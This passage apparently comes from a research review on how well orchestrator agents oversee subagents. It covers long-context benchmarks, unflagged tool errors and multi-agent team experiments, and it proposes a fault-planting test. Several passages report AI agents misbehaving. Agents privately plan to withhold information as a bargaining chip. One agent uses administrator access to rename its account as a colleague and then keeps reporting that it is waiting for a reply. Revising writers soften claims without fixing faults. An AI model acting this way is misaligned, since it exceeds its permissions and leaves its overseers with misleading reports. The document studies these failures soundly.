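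| Context length (tokens) | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 | 91.1 | 85.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 79.4 | 68.1 |

Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the parents version at one million tokens. It can therefore collect nearly every direct match from a very long text, but it is less reliable at following a trail through the same amount of text. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 79.4 would mean that a model missed about one point in five and that about one in five of the points it listed were wrong. The longer prompts also contain larger graphs, so length may not be the only reason for the drop in score.

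Anthropic has since released two newer versions. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in areas such as coding and reasoning, so the current model may also do better at long contexts. But its context window is still one million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

Developers may also be moving away from such tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists only one test under "Long context", ProgramBench, and a version of it also appears under "Multi-Agent". Long programming jobs are more realistic than artificial graphs, but if the score depends only on the finished program, it won't show which faults the model noticed while working.

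### Omissions and errors that nobody flags

Some anomalies consist of something missing. A subagent that checks supplier payments might skip December, and its report would contain no false statement.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice missing text. The researchers gave models a document and a copy with some parts deleted, then asked them to list the deletions. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an F1 score of 69.6%, even though the texts averaged only about 5,000 tokens. The researchers suggest that a gap gives the model nothing to attend to. Scores rose considerably when they marked the gaps with placeholders.

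Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and newer models may do much better. But an orchestrator usually has a harder task than the one in *AbsenceBench*, because it doesn't have the complete original. To notice that December is missing, it has to work out from the assignment what the report should contain.

Agents also receive many errors that aren't marked as errors. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025) surveyed servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. These servers can mark a failed call with an error flag. In automated tests, they returned 5,983 results without the flag, and GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of them (59%) described errors. One search tool returned only "error: job", and an academic search tool returned a message suggesting a retry with "0 or fewer IDs".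 Many servers required a login that the testers did not have, which probably raised the number of errors. Still, an orchestrator that relied on the flag would have treated all of these errors as normal results.

GPT-4.1 found the errors because the researchers had asked it to judge the results. The result shows how often errors go unflagged, but not how often a busy agent would notice them. Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring this in their due-diligence experiment, where they hid conflicts in the documents for a larger job. Single agents flagged only about a third of the conflicts for which they had read both values.

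### Why longer contexts lower accuracy

One proposed cause is competition for attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each token in its context influences the next step. The model gives every token a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the token that matters has score *s* and *n* other tokens have score 0, the important token's weight is

e^*s* / (e^*s* + *n*).

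With *s* = 10, the weight is 69% among 10,000 other tokens, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. Real models have many layers of attention and can learn to give important tokens higher scores, so their accuracy doesn't have to fall this fast. But the formula still shows why adding text, even irrelevant text, can make a fact harder for a model to pick out.

Material similar to the answer does more damage than irrelevant material. In the same example, a misleading token with a score of 9 takes as much weight as about 8,100 tokens with a score of 0. *Context Rot* (2025), by Hong, Troynikov and Huber of the software company Chroma, tested such distractors on 18 models. A question might ask what writing advice somebody got from a college classmate when the text also contained advice from a college professor. Even one distractor lowered scores, and several lowered them further. This is a problem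 for an orchestrator because subagents on related tasks tend to produce similar reports, such as five ledgers full of account numbers, which are closer to distractors than to filler.

The position of information in the context also affects how well models use it. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models did best when it came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. An orchestrator with this weakness would check the tenth of twenty reports less well than the first or the last.

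*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even on questions for which the models could retrieve all the relevant evidence. It fell when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with blank space, and even when they blocked the model from attending to that text. Blocking left nothing to compete for attention or distract the model, so none of the effects above can fully explain the drop. Perhaps models reason less well at positions far into a text, which may be rarer in their training data. Having a model copy out the evidence before answering recovered some of the lost accuracy.

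A model's earlier mistakes can also lead it to make more. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2026) gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer errors. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model made new ones. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

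Current leading models reason before they answer, so the last finding suggests that an orchestrator built on one may be less likely than older models to copy its own arithmetic mistakes. The experiment did not test whether accepting one faulty report makes an orchestrator more likely to accept the next.

### Giving up during long searches

Most of these tests give the model the whole text at once, whereas an agent's context builds up over many steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, warns that researchers often confuse the amount of text a model can take in with the number of steps a task requires. A long task can run in a short context if the software around the model keeps summarizing or discarding old material.

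Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied contexts that build up in this way. They gave four open-weight models difficult questions that required repeated searches of the web or a fixed collection of documents. The models had context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens and could take up to 100 turns. A separate model read each run's answer and the last piece of reasoning before it, then classified how the run ended. On 300 runs, its labels agreed with those of human experts 98.7% of the time.

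Accuracy dropped sharply as runs got longer. Wrong answers in short runs were often confident, but in long runs the models mostly gave up or offered a wrong answer while admitting doubt, well before their context windows were full. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, two of the models ended more than half of their runs this way, and none of their runs ended because the model ran out of space or turns.

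Hard questions take longer to research, so longer runs should fail more often even if length does no harm. Xia and colleagues therefore ran each question five times. Giving up and doubtful wrong answers were also common among the failures on questions that the same model answered correctly in at least four of its five attempts. They also had a model mark each step that showed repeated failure or no progress. Runs were generally more likely to end in giving up or a doubtful wrong answer if they had more such steps than other runs of similar length, or if they were longer than other runs with a similar share of such steps.

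Telling the models to carry on barely helped. With up to two such prompts per run, the share of these failures on BrowseComp fell from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7 and from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen3.5.

Shortening the context had a much larger effect. When the software compacted Qwen3.5's history each time it reached 64,000 tokens, the share fell to 20.2%, and with a limit of 32,000 tokens, to 2.4%. This is better evidence that the context was a cause, because the researchers changed the context and kept the questions the same. However, many of the runs that no longer ended in surrender used up their 100 turns instead. With the 32,000-token limit, 38% finished without an answer.

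Xia and colleagues also let the main agent hand parts of the search to subagents that returned only summaries. The BrowseComp results for two models, as percentages of runs, were:

| How the run ended | Qwen3.5 alone | Qwen3.5 with subagents | GLM-4.7 alone | GLM-4.7 with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 35.0 | 54.0 | 33.8 | 44.0 |
| Gave up, or wrong with doubts | 53.4 | 6.4 | 58.2 | 3.8 |
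| No answer | 0.0 | 30.4 | 0.0 | 42.6 |
| Wrong but confident (remainder) | 11.6 | 9.2 | 8.0 | 9.6 |

Subagents nearly eliminated surrender and raised accuracy, but they required more than twice as many tool calls. The rate of errors in the last row, calculated by subtracting the other rows from 100, hardly changed. An overseer would find these errors the hardest to catch because the answer contains no sign of a problem.

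The benefit also depended on the model. On average across three sets of questions, Qwen3.5 did better with subagents than with any of the other six methods of managing context. GLM-4.7, which was weaker at these tasks on its own, did worse with subagents than with any of the others. An orchestrator that lacks the skill to delegate may gain more from clearing out its own context.

Xia and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 eight times on each BrowseComp question and took the most common answer, which was right 52.7% of the time. Excluding runs that ended with the model giving up or expressing doubt raised this to 62.3%. An orchestrator could screen its subagents' work the same way, but only if it can see their doubts. The classifier that identified these runs read the agent's final reasoning, whereas a short report to an orchestrator might give the answer without the reservations.

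Giving up on a search is a different failure from missing a fault, but a reviewer must also keep looking after many fruitless checks, which are normal because most reports are sound. If such checks make a model more likely to give up, as failed searches seem to, an orchestrator may check its twentieth report less thoroughly than its second. Xia and colleagues did not test this, and they studied only open-weight models because the leading closed ones do not show their reasoning.

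### Tools and their outputs

Tools take up context before an agent does anything, because the model needs a description of each one. Willison noted in 2025 that connecting an agent to GitHub's popular tool server added 93 tools and used 55,000 tokens, or about 590 per tool. In the company accounts example, that connection would raise the orchestrator's load from 17,500 tokens, which includes the reports of five subagents, to 72,500.

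Most of the 1,470 servers in the Microsoft survey were far smaller, with four tools or fewer, although the largest had 256. Output length varied even more. Half of the 1,312 tools that the researchers could test returned an average of 98 tokens or fewer per call, but the mean was 4,431 because a few returned far more, including one that averaged 557,766. Nineteen tools would overfill even a context window of one million tokens within ten calls.

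Microsoft cites studies in which performance fell by up to 85% with large sets of tools and by up to 91% with long outputs. Those are the worst cases, and some models perform much better than others with many tools.

Renney, Nethercott and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Systems*, write that an agent's performance often declines beyond 8 to 12 tools. They describe the evidence as empirical, but they did not test this themselves and cite two company blog posts.

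In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures*, written for the agent-software company LangChain, Fu-Hinthorn (2025) gave GPT-4o 100 customer-service tasks from a simulated shop. He then added up to six unrelated domains, such as a pharmacy and a restaurant, each with 19 tools and its own instructions. A single agent with access to everything scored slightly higher than two multi-agent designs when there was one unrelated domain, but its score dropped sharply when there were two or more.

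This experiment cannot support a limit of 8 to 12 because it added tools in blocks of 19, and the sharp drop came only after at least 38 irrelevant tools. Each block also added instructions, which could have caused some of the decline. LangChain's earlier *Benchmarking Single Agent Performance* (2025) tested at what point a single agent becomes overloaded with instructions and tools. Fu-Hinthorn reports that performance in that test fell significantly as the context grew, even when the added material was irrelevant to the task.

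The other post that Renney and colleagues cite is *MCP Overload: Why Your LLM Agent Doesn't Need 20 Tools*, by the company PromptForward. Any experimental basis for the range of 8 to 12 would have to be in that post. OpenAI, as quoted by Microsoft, advises aiming for fewer than 20 tools at a time and calls this "just a soft suggestion". All of this guidance dates from 2025 or is based on models from that time, so neither number is a reliable limit for the models of late 2026.

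The number of tools matters for orchestrators because many of them call subagents the same way they call tools. To assign a task, the orchestrator has to choose among descriptions, which is harder when they overlap. In the Microsoft survey, 32 servers had a tool named "search". The survey also describes an orchestrator that would have to choose among three subagents for every task on GitHub: one with a browser, one with a command line and one with GitHub's own tools. Each could do the job, but a change made through one might not show up in another.

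An orchestrator has to check its subagents' results as well as assign their tasks. Research on tool counts shows how well a model assigns a task when it has many options, but a model that does this well could still be poor at checking results. In one of Fu-Hinthorn's multi-agent designs, subagents sent their answers to a supervisor, which passed them on to the customer. The supervisor's token use stayed flat as the number of domains grew, but it sometimes garbled a correct answer while rephrasing it. Letting it forward the original wording reduced these errors.

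### What the model knows in advance

In almost every test of long contexts, the prompt specifies what to look for. In *AbsenceBench*, it states that something is missing and includes both versions of the text. An orchestrator asked only to prepare the accounts must first decide that two reports are worth comparing, so its detection rate could be far lower than its score on a test that identifies the pair for it. Scores on these tests are best read as a rough upper limit on what the same model would notice unprompted in a text of similar length and difficulty.

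Most of the tests also include no equivalent of a fault-free report. Every haystack in the basic needle test contains a needle, so the test can't measure a model's false alarm rate. F1 penalizes false alarms, but it also depends on how common the targets are. An overseer that detects 80% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of fault-free reports has an F1 of about 86% if half the reports are faulty, but about 38% if only 2% are.

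The essays and lists of links used as surrounding text in these tests also contain no claims about their own quality. A subagent, however, may report that every payment matches an invoice, and the orchestrator has to decide whether to believe it. A model that can find any sentence in a million tokens might still take that claim at face value.

These tests vary the number of tokens, not the number of agents. Twenty reports of 2,000 tokens take up as much context as two reports of 20,000, but they come from ten times as many sources and give the orchestrator 190 pairs to compare instead of one. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary the number of reports while keeping their total length constant, hide faults in a few of them, and ask the orchestrator only to do its usual job. They could then repeat the test with an explicit warning about faults to see how many the orchestrator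 had missed because it could not find them and how many because it was not looking.

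## Experiments that vary the number of agents and the manager's powers

Experiments on agent teams vary how many agents share a task, how they communicate and what the agent in charge may do. They come closer to an orchestrator's situation than long-context tests, which vary how much text one model reads. But nearly all the team experiments score the finished task, not the faults that an orchestrator caught along the way.

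### Teams with and without an orchestrator

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, three agents work separately and the software joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralized team, an orchestrator divides the work among three subagents, checks their results and can order further rounds, up to five in all. A decentralized team has no orchestrator, and its three members debate each other's answers. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the subagents exchange messages.

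The researchers tried these five designs with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They tested nine models on four of the sets and eight on the other two, because Anthropic had withdrawn one model, which made 260 configurations. Every design had the same prompts and tools and the same total budget for reasoning, which averaged 4,800 tokens per task, so the agents in a team had to share a budget that a single agent could use alone.

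The results ranged from a gain of 80.8% over the single agent to a loss of 70.0%:

| Tasks | Single agent | Centralized team | Relative change, centralized | Range across all four kinds of team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | +57% to +80.8% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% | −35% to +9.2% |
| Office work (Workbench) | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% | −11% to +6% |
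| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% | −15% to −2% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% | −19% to +2% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the gain of 80.8% is a rise of 28 percentage points. Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%.

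Kim and colleagues attribute the spread in results to how well each task can be divided. In financial analysis, one subagent can follow the news while another reads company filings and a third studies operations. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. When a team had to make a stone wall, one subagent looked up the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. The team used much of its reasoning budget on messages, while a single agent needed only three turns to do the same job.

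The paper also concludes that teams stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The evidence for this threshold is weaker than the paper suggests. The regression term that combines the single agent's score with the number of agents has a p-value of 0.004 in the simplest analysis, but 0.105 after correcting for the fact that all 260 results come from only six sets of tasks.

### What the error figures measure

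Kim and colleagues report that errors at "trace level" grow by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams and 4.4 in centralized ones. On the paper's task-level measure, errors grow by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3, so the evidence that an orchestrator catches most of its subagents' errors seems weaker than it would from the trace-level figures alone.

The task-level measure is simple. If *P* is the share of tasks solved, it is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

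(1 − *P*(team)) / (1 − *P*(single)).

The single agent failed 53.4% of tasks on average, so even a team that failed every task would score only 1.87. The average success rates in the paper give ratios slightly below its stated range:

| Design | Average success | Turns per task | Task-level ratio | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 1.18 | 17.2 |
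| Decentralized | 47.7% | 26.1 | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 27.7 | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The paper defines the trace-level factor as the extra computational work that results from coordination failures between agents, which the researchers estimated from the tokens in the traces. A factor of 17.2 therefore does not mean that a team made 17 times as many mistakes, and the drop to 4.4 is not a detection rate. Each design has a single value for all six sets of tasks, so the factor cannot show whether an orchestrator does better on some tasks than on others. It is also hard to interpret because independent teams have the highest factor, although the paper's classification records no coordination failures in them, since their members never interact. In the regression, the factor by itself did not help to predict success (p = 0.658).

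The paper's breakdown of errors by type says more about oversight. Independent and centralized teams both had three agents doing the work, but only the centralized teams had an orchestrator to check it:

| Type of error | Independent | Centralized | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory statements | 16.8% | 9.1% | 46% |
| Accumulated numerical error | 23.2% | 18.3% | 21% |
| Omission of established facts | 24.1% | 8.3% | 66% |

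The reductions in the last column are only a rough guide to how well the orchestrator noticed errors, because it also assigned the work and could order further rounds, which may have prevented some errors. The reductions are smallest for numerical errors, which would matter most in a job like checking a company's accounts.

### Larger teams on a fixed budget

Since the main experiments always used three subagents or three peers, they cannot show where an orchestrator becomes overloaded. Kim and colleagues also ran a smaller test with teams of up to nine agents, using two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven agents and worse with more. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, centralized teams gained little from having more than five agents.

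These peaks concern success at the task, and the fixed budget could produce them even if the orchestrator read every report perfectly. The researchers fitted a formula for the number of turns *T* that a team of *n* agents takes:

*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724.

For ten agents it gives about 157 turns. A budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens would then leave 31 tokens per turn, compared with 667 for a single agent that takes 7.2 turns. The paper infers a "hard resource ceiling" beyond three or four agents, but this ceiling assumes that the whole team shares a fixed budget, and it would not apply if each new subagent had its own. The figure for ten agents is also an extrapolation, because the teams in the main experiments had at most four members, including the orchestrator.

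These small budgets also kept the agents' own reasoning short. The experiment therefore barely tests the ability that fell steeply in the ledger experiment, where a single agent's context grew to tens of thousands of tokens.

### From two agents to a hundred

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 agents in which no agent supervised the others. Each agent held one part of the data for a computing problem and had to submit the answer to the whole problem. In the easiest problems, such as finding the largest number, one agent only needs to collect a result from each of the others. The hardest, such as sorting a list spread across the team, may require every agent to exchange data with every other.

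The researchers ran 30 problems with three open-weight models and three ways of communicating. They also gave a single agent all the data at once. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the success rates were:

| Agents | Easiest problems, team | Easiest problems, single agent with all the data | Hardest problems, team | Hardest problems, single agent with all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.0% | 96.7% | 41.0% | 80.0% |
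| 5 | 65.0% | 93.3% | 22.0% | 73.3% |
| 10 | 51.3% | 76.7% | 9.0% | 60.0% |
| 20 | 48.0% | 63.3% | 7.0% | 43.3% |
| 50 | 18.0% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 26.7% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |

The single agent's success rate fell along with the teams'. Each agent's share of the data stays the same size, so a hundred agents hold 50 times as much data as two. Comparing the teams with the single agent helps to separate the effect of more data from the effect of more agents. On the easiest problems, the team's success rate fell from 85% of the single agent's to 50%, and on the hardest from 51% to zero. Larger teams therefore declined more than the extra data explains, but this additional decline was much smaller than the drop in their raw success rates.

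An orchestrator could make the same mistakes as these agents. In 37.2% of the classified runs, an agent submitted an answer before it had heard from enough of the others. One had contacted only 28 of the 100 agents. In 28.6% of runs, an agent had received all the data but computed the wrong answer. Agents attempted some verification in more than 95% of runs, whether or not the run succeeded, so the presence of a check is little evidence of its quality.

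A leader sometimes emerged without the agents being told to choose one. When 20 agents looked for the largest number, nearly all messages went to one of them, which suited the problem well. Liu, Yang and colleagues report that on the hardest problems such leaders made results worse because the volume of data overwhelmed them. This is the experiment's closest parallel to an overloaded orchestrator. But the researchers did not assign leaders at random, so the runs with a leader may have differed in other ways. The leaders were also combining data, not checking it for faults.

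### Doubling a team of peers

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), doubling the number of agents also added work, because each agent always had two tasks. Each task required four pieces of information spread across the team, and a public directory showed who held what. Agents could request and send information at no cost, and their instructions were to maximize the whole group's revenue. Again, no agent supervised the others.

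With perfect play, ten agents completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds and twenty completed about 400. Of the eight models tested, six fell further behind perfect play when the team doubled, and two of the weakest improved slightly:

| Model | Tasks, 10 agents | Tasks, 20 agents | Share of perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 292.6 | 79% → 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 203.6 | 65% → 51% |
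| o3-mini | 102.8 | 187.0 | 50% → 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.4 | 81.6 | 41% → 20% |
| o3 | 34.4 | 73.4 | 17% → 18% |

DeepSeek-R1's results varied widely between runs, so its apparent collapse is uncertain. The paper also reports that "pipeline efficiency", the share of feasible tasks that agents submit, fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the figures for twenty agents equal the number of completed tasks divided by 400, a different measure from the one used for ten agents. Total tasks are a safer comparison, and they show a moderate loss for most models.

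In a further test with ten agents, Yadav and colleagues had the software answer every request for information automatically. Agents running OpenAI's o3 then reached 95% of perfect play, compared with 17% when they decided for themselves what to send. They had known what to ask for but had often withheld what others needed, and some wrote privately about keeping information to bargain with. A small bonus for sharing nearly tripled their output. Subagents may withhold less, because they have a clearer duty to report to an orchestrator than these peers had to one another. But if they do withhold information, the orchestrator cannot recover it by reading their reports more carefully.

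### The power to reject work

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) varied the manager's powers rather than the number of agents. Five AI agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager) wrote a business report on a gaming laptop from its specifications and customer reviews. In the "flat" version, the manager could comment on the work but had to pass it on. In the "hierarchical" version, it could reject any worker's output and order a revision, up to twice per report.

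Each version of the team wrote one report on each of 43 laptops, for a total of 86 runs. For a given laptop, the same AI models filled the same roles in both versions. Five models then graded the reports from 1 to 5.

The flat teams' reports scored slightly higher for usefulness, averaging 4.72 against the hierarchical teams' 4.62 (p = 0.009). They also scored higher for clarity (p = 0.030), although that result depends on which models do the grading. The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports and preferred the flat team's in 21 of the 39 judgements that were not ties, too small a majority to confirm the models' scores.

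The difference arose during revision. The hierarchical team's first draft was about as long as the flat team's report and contained no more hedging. When the writer revised a draft, it typically kept 88% of the text and added qualifications. The final hierarchical reports contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". Agachan and colleagues argue that a language model treats criticism it cannot verify as a social cue to comply, so it softens its claims without reconsidering the analysis. They recommend basing the decision to revise on failed checks, such as those for missing sections or unsupported claims, rather than on the manager's general opinion of the quality.

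This explanation fits the drafts, but the experiment does not isolate the power to reject as cleanly as the paper claims, because the hierarchical manager also read the team's entire shared record after every step, while the flat manager read only the latest output. Some of the added hedging may also have reflected honest uncertainty rather than evasion, and a word count cannot distinguish the two.

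The experiment could not test whether a manager with more power catches more faults, because there were almost none to catch. In 85 of the 86 reports, every specification in the product listing was correct. The experiment is more informative about what happens after an orchestrator objects. Wang and colleagues found failed runs in which agents acknowledged a problem and carried on, and softening a claim is a similar response. If an orchestrator rejects the statement that every payment matches an invoice, the agent may reply that payments "appear to match", which is harder to prove wrong but leaves the fault in place.

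### A stronger orchestrator or stronger subagents

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested where a team should put a strong model if it can afford only one. In the experiments, which used open-weight Qwen3 models, an orchestrator with 8 or 32 billion parameters directed three subagents that searched the web, ran code and read files. The researchers varied the subagents' size from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and switched step-by-step reasoning on or off separately for the orchestrator and the subagents.

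Reasoning in the orchestrator made the largest difference. These are the accuracies when all the agents had 8 billion parameters:

| Which agents reason | General assistant tasks (GAIA) | Competition mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 20.0% |
| Subagents only | 15.8% | 25.0% |
| Orchestrator only | 23.0% | 55.0% |
| All | 24.8% | 55.0% |

When the 8-billion-parameter orchestrator used reasoning, the size of its subagents made little difference to its GAIA score, which was 23.0% with small subagents, 23.0% with medium ones and 23.6% with large ones. Without reasoning, the scores were 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3%.

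Żywot and colleagues conclude that the orchestrator's capacity drives performance. Their results support this for reasoning but not clearly for model size. When every agent reasoned and the subagents had 8 billion parameters, the smaller orchestrator scored 24.8% on GAIA and the larger one scored 21.2%.

Kim and colleagues found a slight advantage for strong subagents. They paired a strong and a weak model from the same company on web research and tried each in both roles. With strong subagents and a weak orchestrator, the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pairs scored 21%, 42% and 23%, compared with 19%, 37% and 18% when the roles were reversed. Differences of two to five points on 100 questions could easily be chance. Kim and colleagues also swapped whole models, whereas the big effect in the Qwen3 experiment came from switching on reasoning.

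Neither study shows that a better orchestrator oversees its subagents better. In the Qwen3 teams, reasoning cut the orchestrator's average number of tool calls from 2.7 to 1.1 per question. Reasoning seems to have helped because the orchestrator planned the work better and delegated less of it, which also left fewer results to check. An experiment that scores only the final answer cannot separate these benefits from better judgement of what the subagents returned.

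### Uneven teams and expert designs

How a team divides its work may matter more than its size. Ji, Hyun and Chen (2026), in *Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI*, tested teams of up to 50 simulated firefighters, drones, helicopters and bulldozers on 25 wildfire missions. At each step, managers collected progress reports from these workers, combined them and revised the assignments if necessary. In a human expert's design for the largest mission, one top manager oversaw five group managers, who each directed an average of ten workers.

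The researchers compared hierarchies from three sources: a human expert, a language model whose designs a second model criticized, and a language model without a critic. They measured how much the span of control varied between managers in the same hierarchy. More uneven designs had lower success rates:

| Designer of the hierarchy | Variance in span of control | Missions that succeeded | Failed through poor allocation of work | Failed through too little replanning |
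|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 1.48 | 53.1% | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| Model with critic | 5.08 | 42.2% | 21.0% | 17.6% |
| Model without critic | 7.48 | 35.2% | 29.6% | 18.8% |

This is a correlation, because the researchers did not vary the span of control alone. The less successful hierarchies also had more layers on average, and the designs without a critic often had unnecessary managers and groups. The failures point to poor assignments more than to missed reports. Poor allocation accounted for 18% of failures under the expert's designs and 46% under those without a critic, while too little replanning accounted for 29% in both. A language model classified the failures, so these shares are approximate.

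*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) found an even larger effect of design. On a benchmark that requires planning, tracking changes and finding facts in long texts, GPT-5 scored 57.0% when it worked alone and chose the most common of several answers. Two frameworks that automatically organize teams scored 4.3 and 6.0 percentage points higher, at 2.5 and 1.9 times the cost. A team that experts designed for the task scored 96.5% at about the same cost as GPT-5 alone. The same approach raised GPT-OSS's score from 26.1% to 36.1%, but did not help GPT-4o, which kept making errors in calculation and retrieval.

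A good division of work can prevent faults, which leaves fewer for an orchestrator to catch. A team might therefore score 96.5% because its overseer is excellent or because it needs little oversight.

### An experiment that could find the limit

None of these experiments planted faults and counted how many an orchestrator caught as its team grew. Zhang and colleagues planted conflicts in their due-diligence documents, but they compared delegating the work with using a single agent and did not test teams of increasing size. An experiment that planted faults and varied team size could measure the limit directly.

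It could start with prepared reports in place of live subagents, so that the quality of the reports stays the same as their number grows. One series of tests would hold the total text constant, and another would hold the length of each report constant:

| Reports | Length of each when the total is 60,000 tokens | Total when each has 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
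| 20 | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| 40 | 1,500 | 120,000 |

In the constant-total series, researchers could cut the same text into 5, 10, 20 or 40 reports. Some faults, such as a total that does not match its entries, would lie within one report. Others, such as a supplier and an employee with the same bank account, would appear only when the orchestrator compares two reports. The two mentions of the account number would have to be at least 12,000 tokens apart to fall in different reports however the text is cut. Half of the batches would contain no fault, so researchers could measure false alarms.

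The results would show what sets the limit. If only the amount of text matters, detection should stay level in the constant-total series and fall in the other. If the number of sources also matters, detection should fall in both. If the main difficulty is comparing reports, faults that span two reports should become harder to catch as the number of reports grows, even when the total text stays the same. Faults within one report should not become harder to catch.

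A lower detection rate could also mean that the orchestrator has become more cautious about raising alerts. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates caution from ability with the measure

*d*′ = *z*(*D*) − *z*(*F*),

where *D* is the detection rate, *F* is the false alarm rate and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. An orchestrator that detects 80% of faults with 5% false alarms has a *d*′ of 2.49. One that detects 60% with 1% false alarms has a *d*′ of 2.58, so it distinguishes faults from sound work about equally well but needs more evidence before it speaks up. A change of instructions might fix that, whereas a fall in *d*′ would suggest a real loss of ability.

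The experiment would be large but feasible. Distinguishing an 80% detection rate from a 70% rate takes about 290 faults per condition, at the 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of finding the difference. The table has seven distinct conditions, because both series include 20 reports of 3,000 tokens. With one fault in each faulty batch and an equal number of sound batches, an orchestrator would read about 235 million tokens across all seven for each kind of fault. Using the same faults in every condition could reduce that total.

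Live subagents could then replace the prepared reports, which would let the orchestrator ask questions and reject work. Researchers could record whether each fault reached the orchestrator, whether the orchestrator noticed it, and whether the final accounts were correct. The orchestrator's reasoning budget would have to grow with the number of reports. Otherwise, detection might fall only because the orchestrator had less time to think about each one.

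## Failed runs and reports from systems in use

Until someone runs such an experiment, the most direct information about how orchestrators work comes from traces of failed runs and reports by engineers who operate agent teams. Traces can show where an agent overlooked evidence, which a score for the finished task cannot. The engineers' reports cover far larger teams, some with hundreds of agents, but contain few measurements.

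### Tracing faults through 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues used traces from two public collections to study where the fault in a failed run began and whether anything in the trace contradicted that fault. The first collection, Who&When, contains 184 failed attempts to answer research questions. In 58, the team was Magentic-One, whose orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and an agent that runs commands. In the other 126, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team of experts under a manager for each question. The second collection, MAD, supplied 19 traces from a mixture of systems.

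Separate copies of Anthropic's model Claude annotated the traces, each reading one trace in full and filling in a form with 38 fields. Each copy identified the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, then looked for text that contradicted the fault before the run ended. It recorded whether an agent acted on that text, acknowledged it without acting, had it in its input but never mentioned it, or never saw it. It also recorded who flagged a problem, what response followed and whether that removed the fault. Each entry that named a step had to point to a place in the trace so readers could check it.

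Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a run from a simulated software company. This run involved only one agent and is not among the 95. The agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored, copy the code and start a server. It had administrator access to the company's chat program, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Turner in the directory. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

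| Part of the record | This run |
|---|---|
| Where the fault began | The decision to rename the account |
| False belief | Alex Turner has received the question |
| Contrary evidence | Visible in two of the agent's observations |
| Who flagged a problem | Nobody |
| Response | None |
| Outcome | No code copied, and the account still renamed |

If this agent had been a subagent, its orchestrator would have read repeated reports that the agent was waiting for Alex Turner, which is a normal thing for a worker to report. The repetition might have prompted the orchestrator to check, but it would have had to open a trace of 201 events to find the cause.

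### What agents did with the evidence

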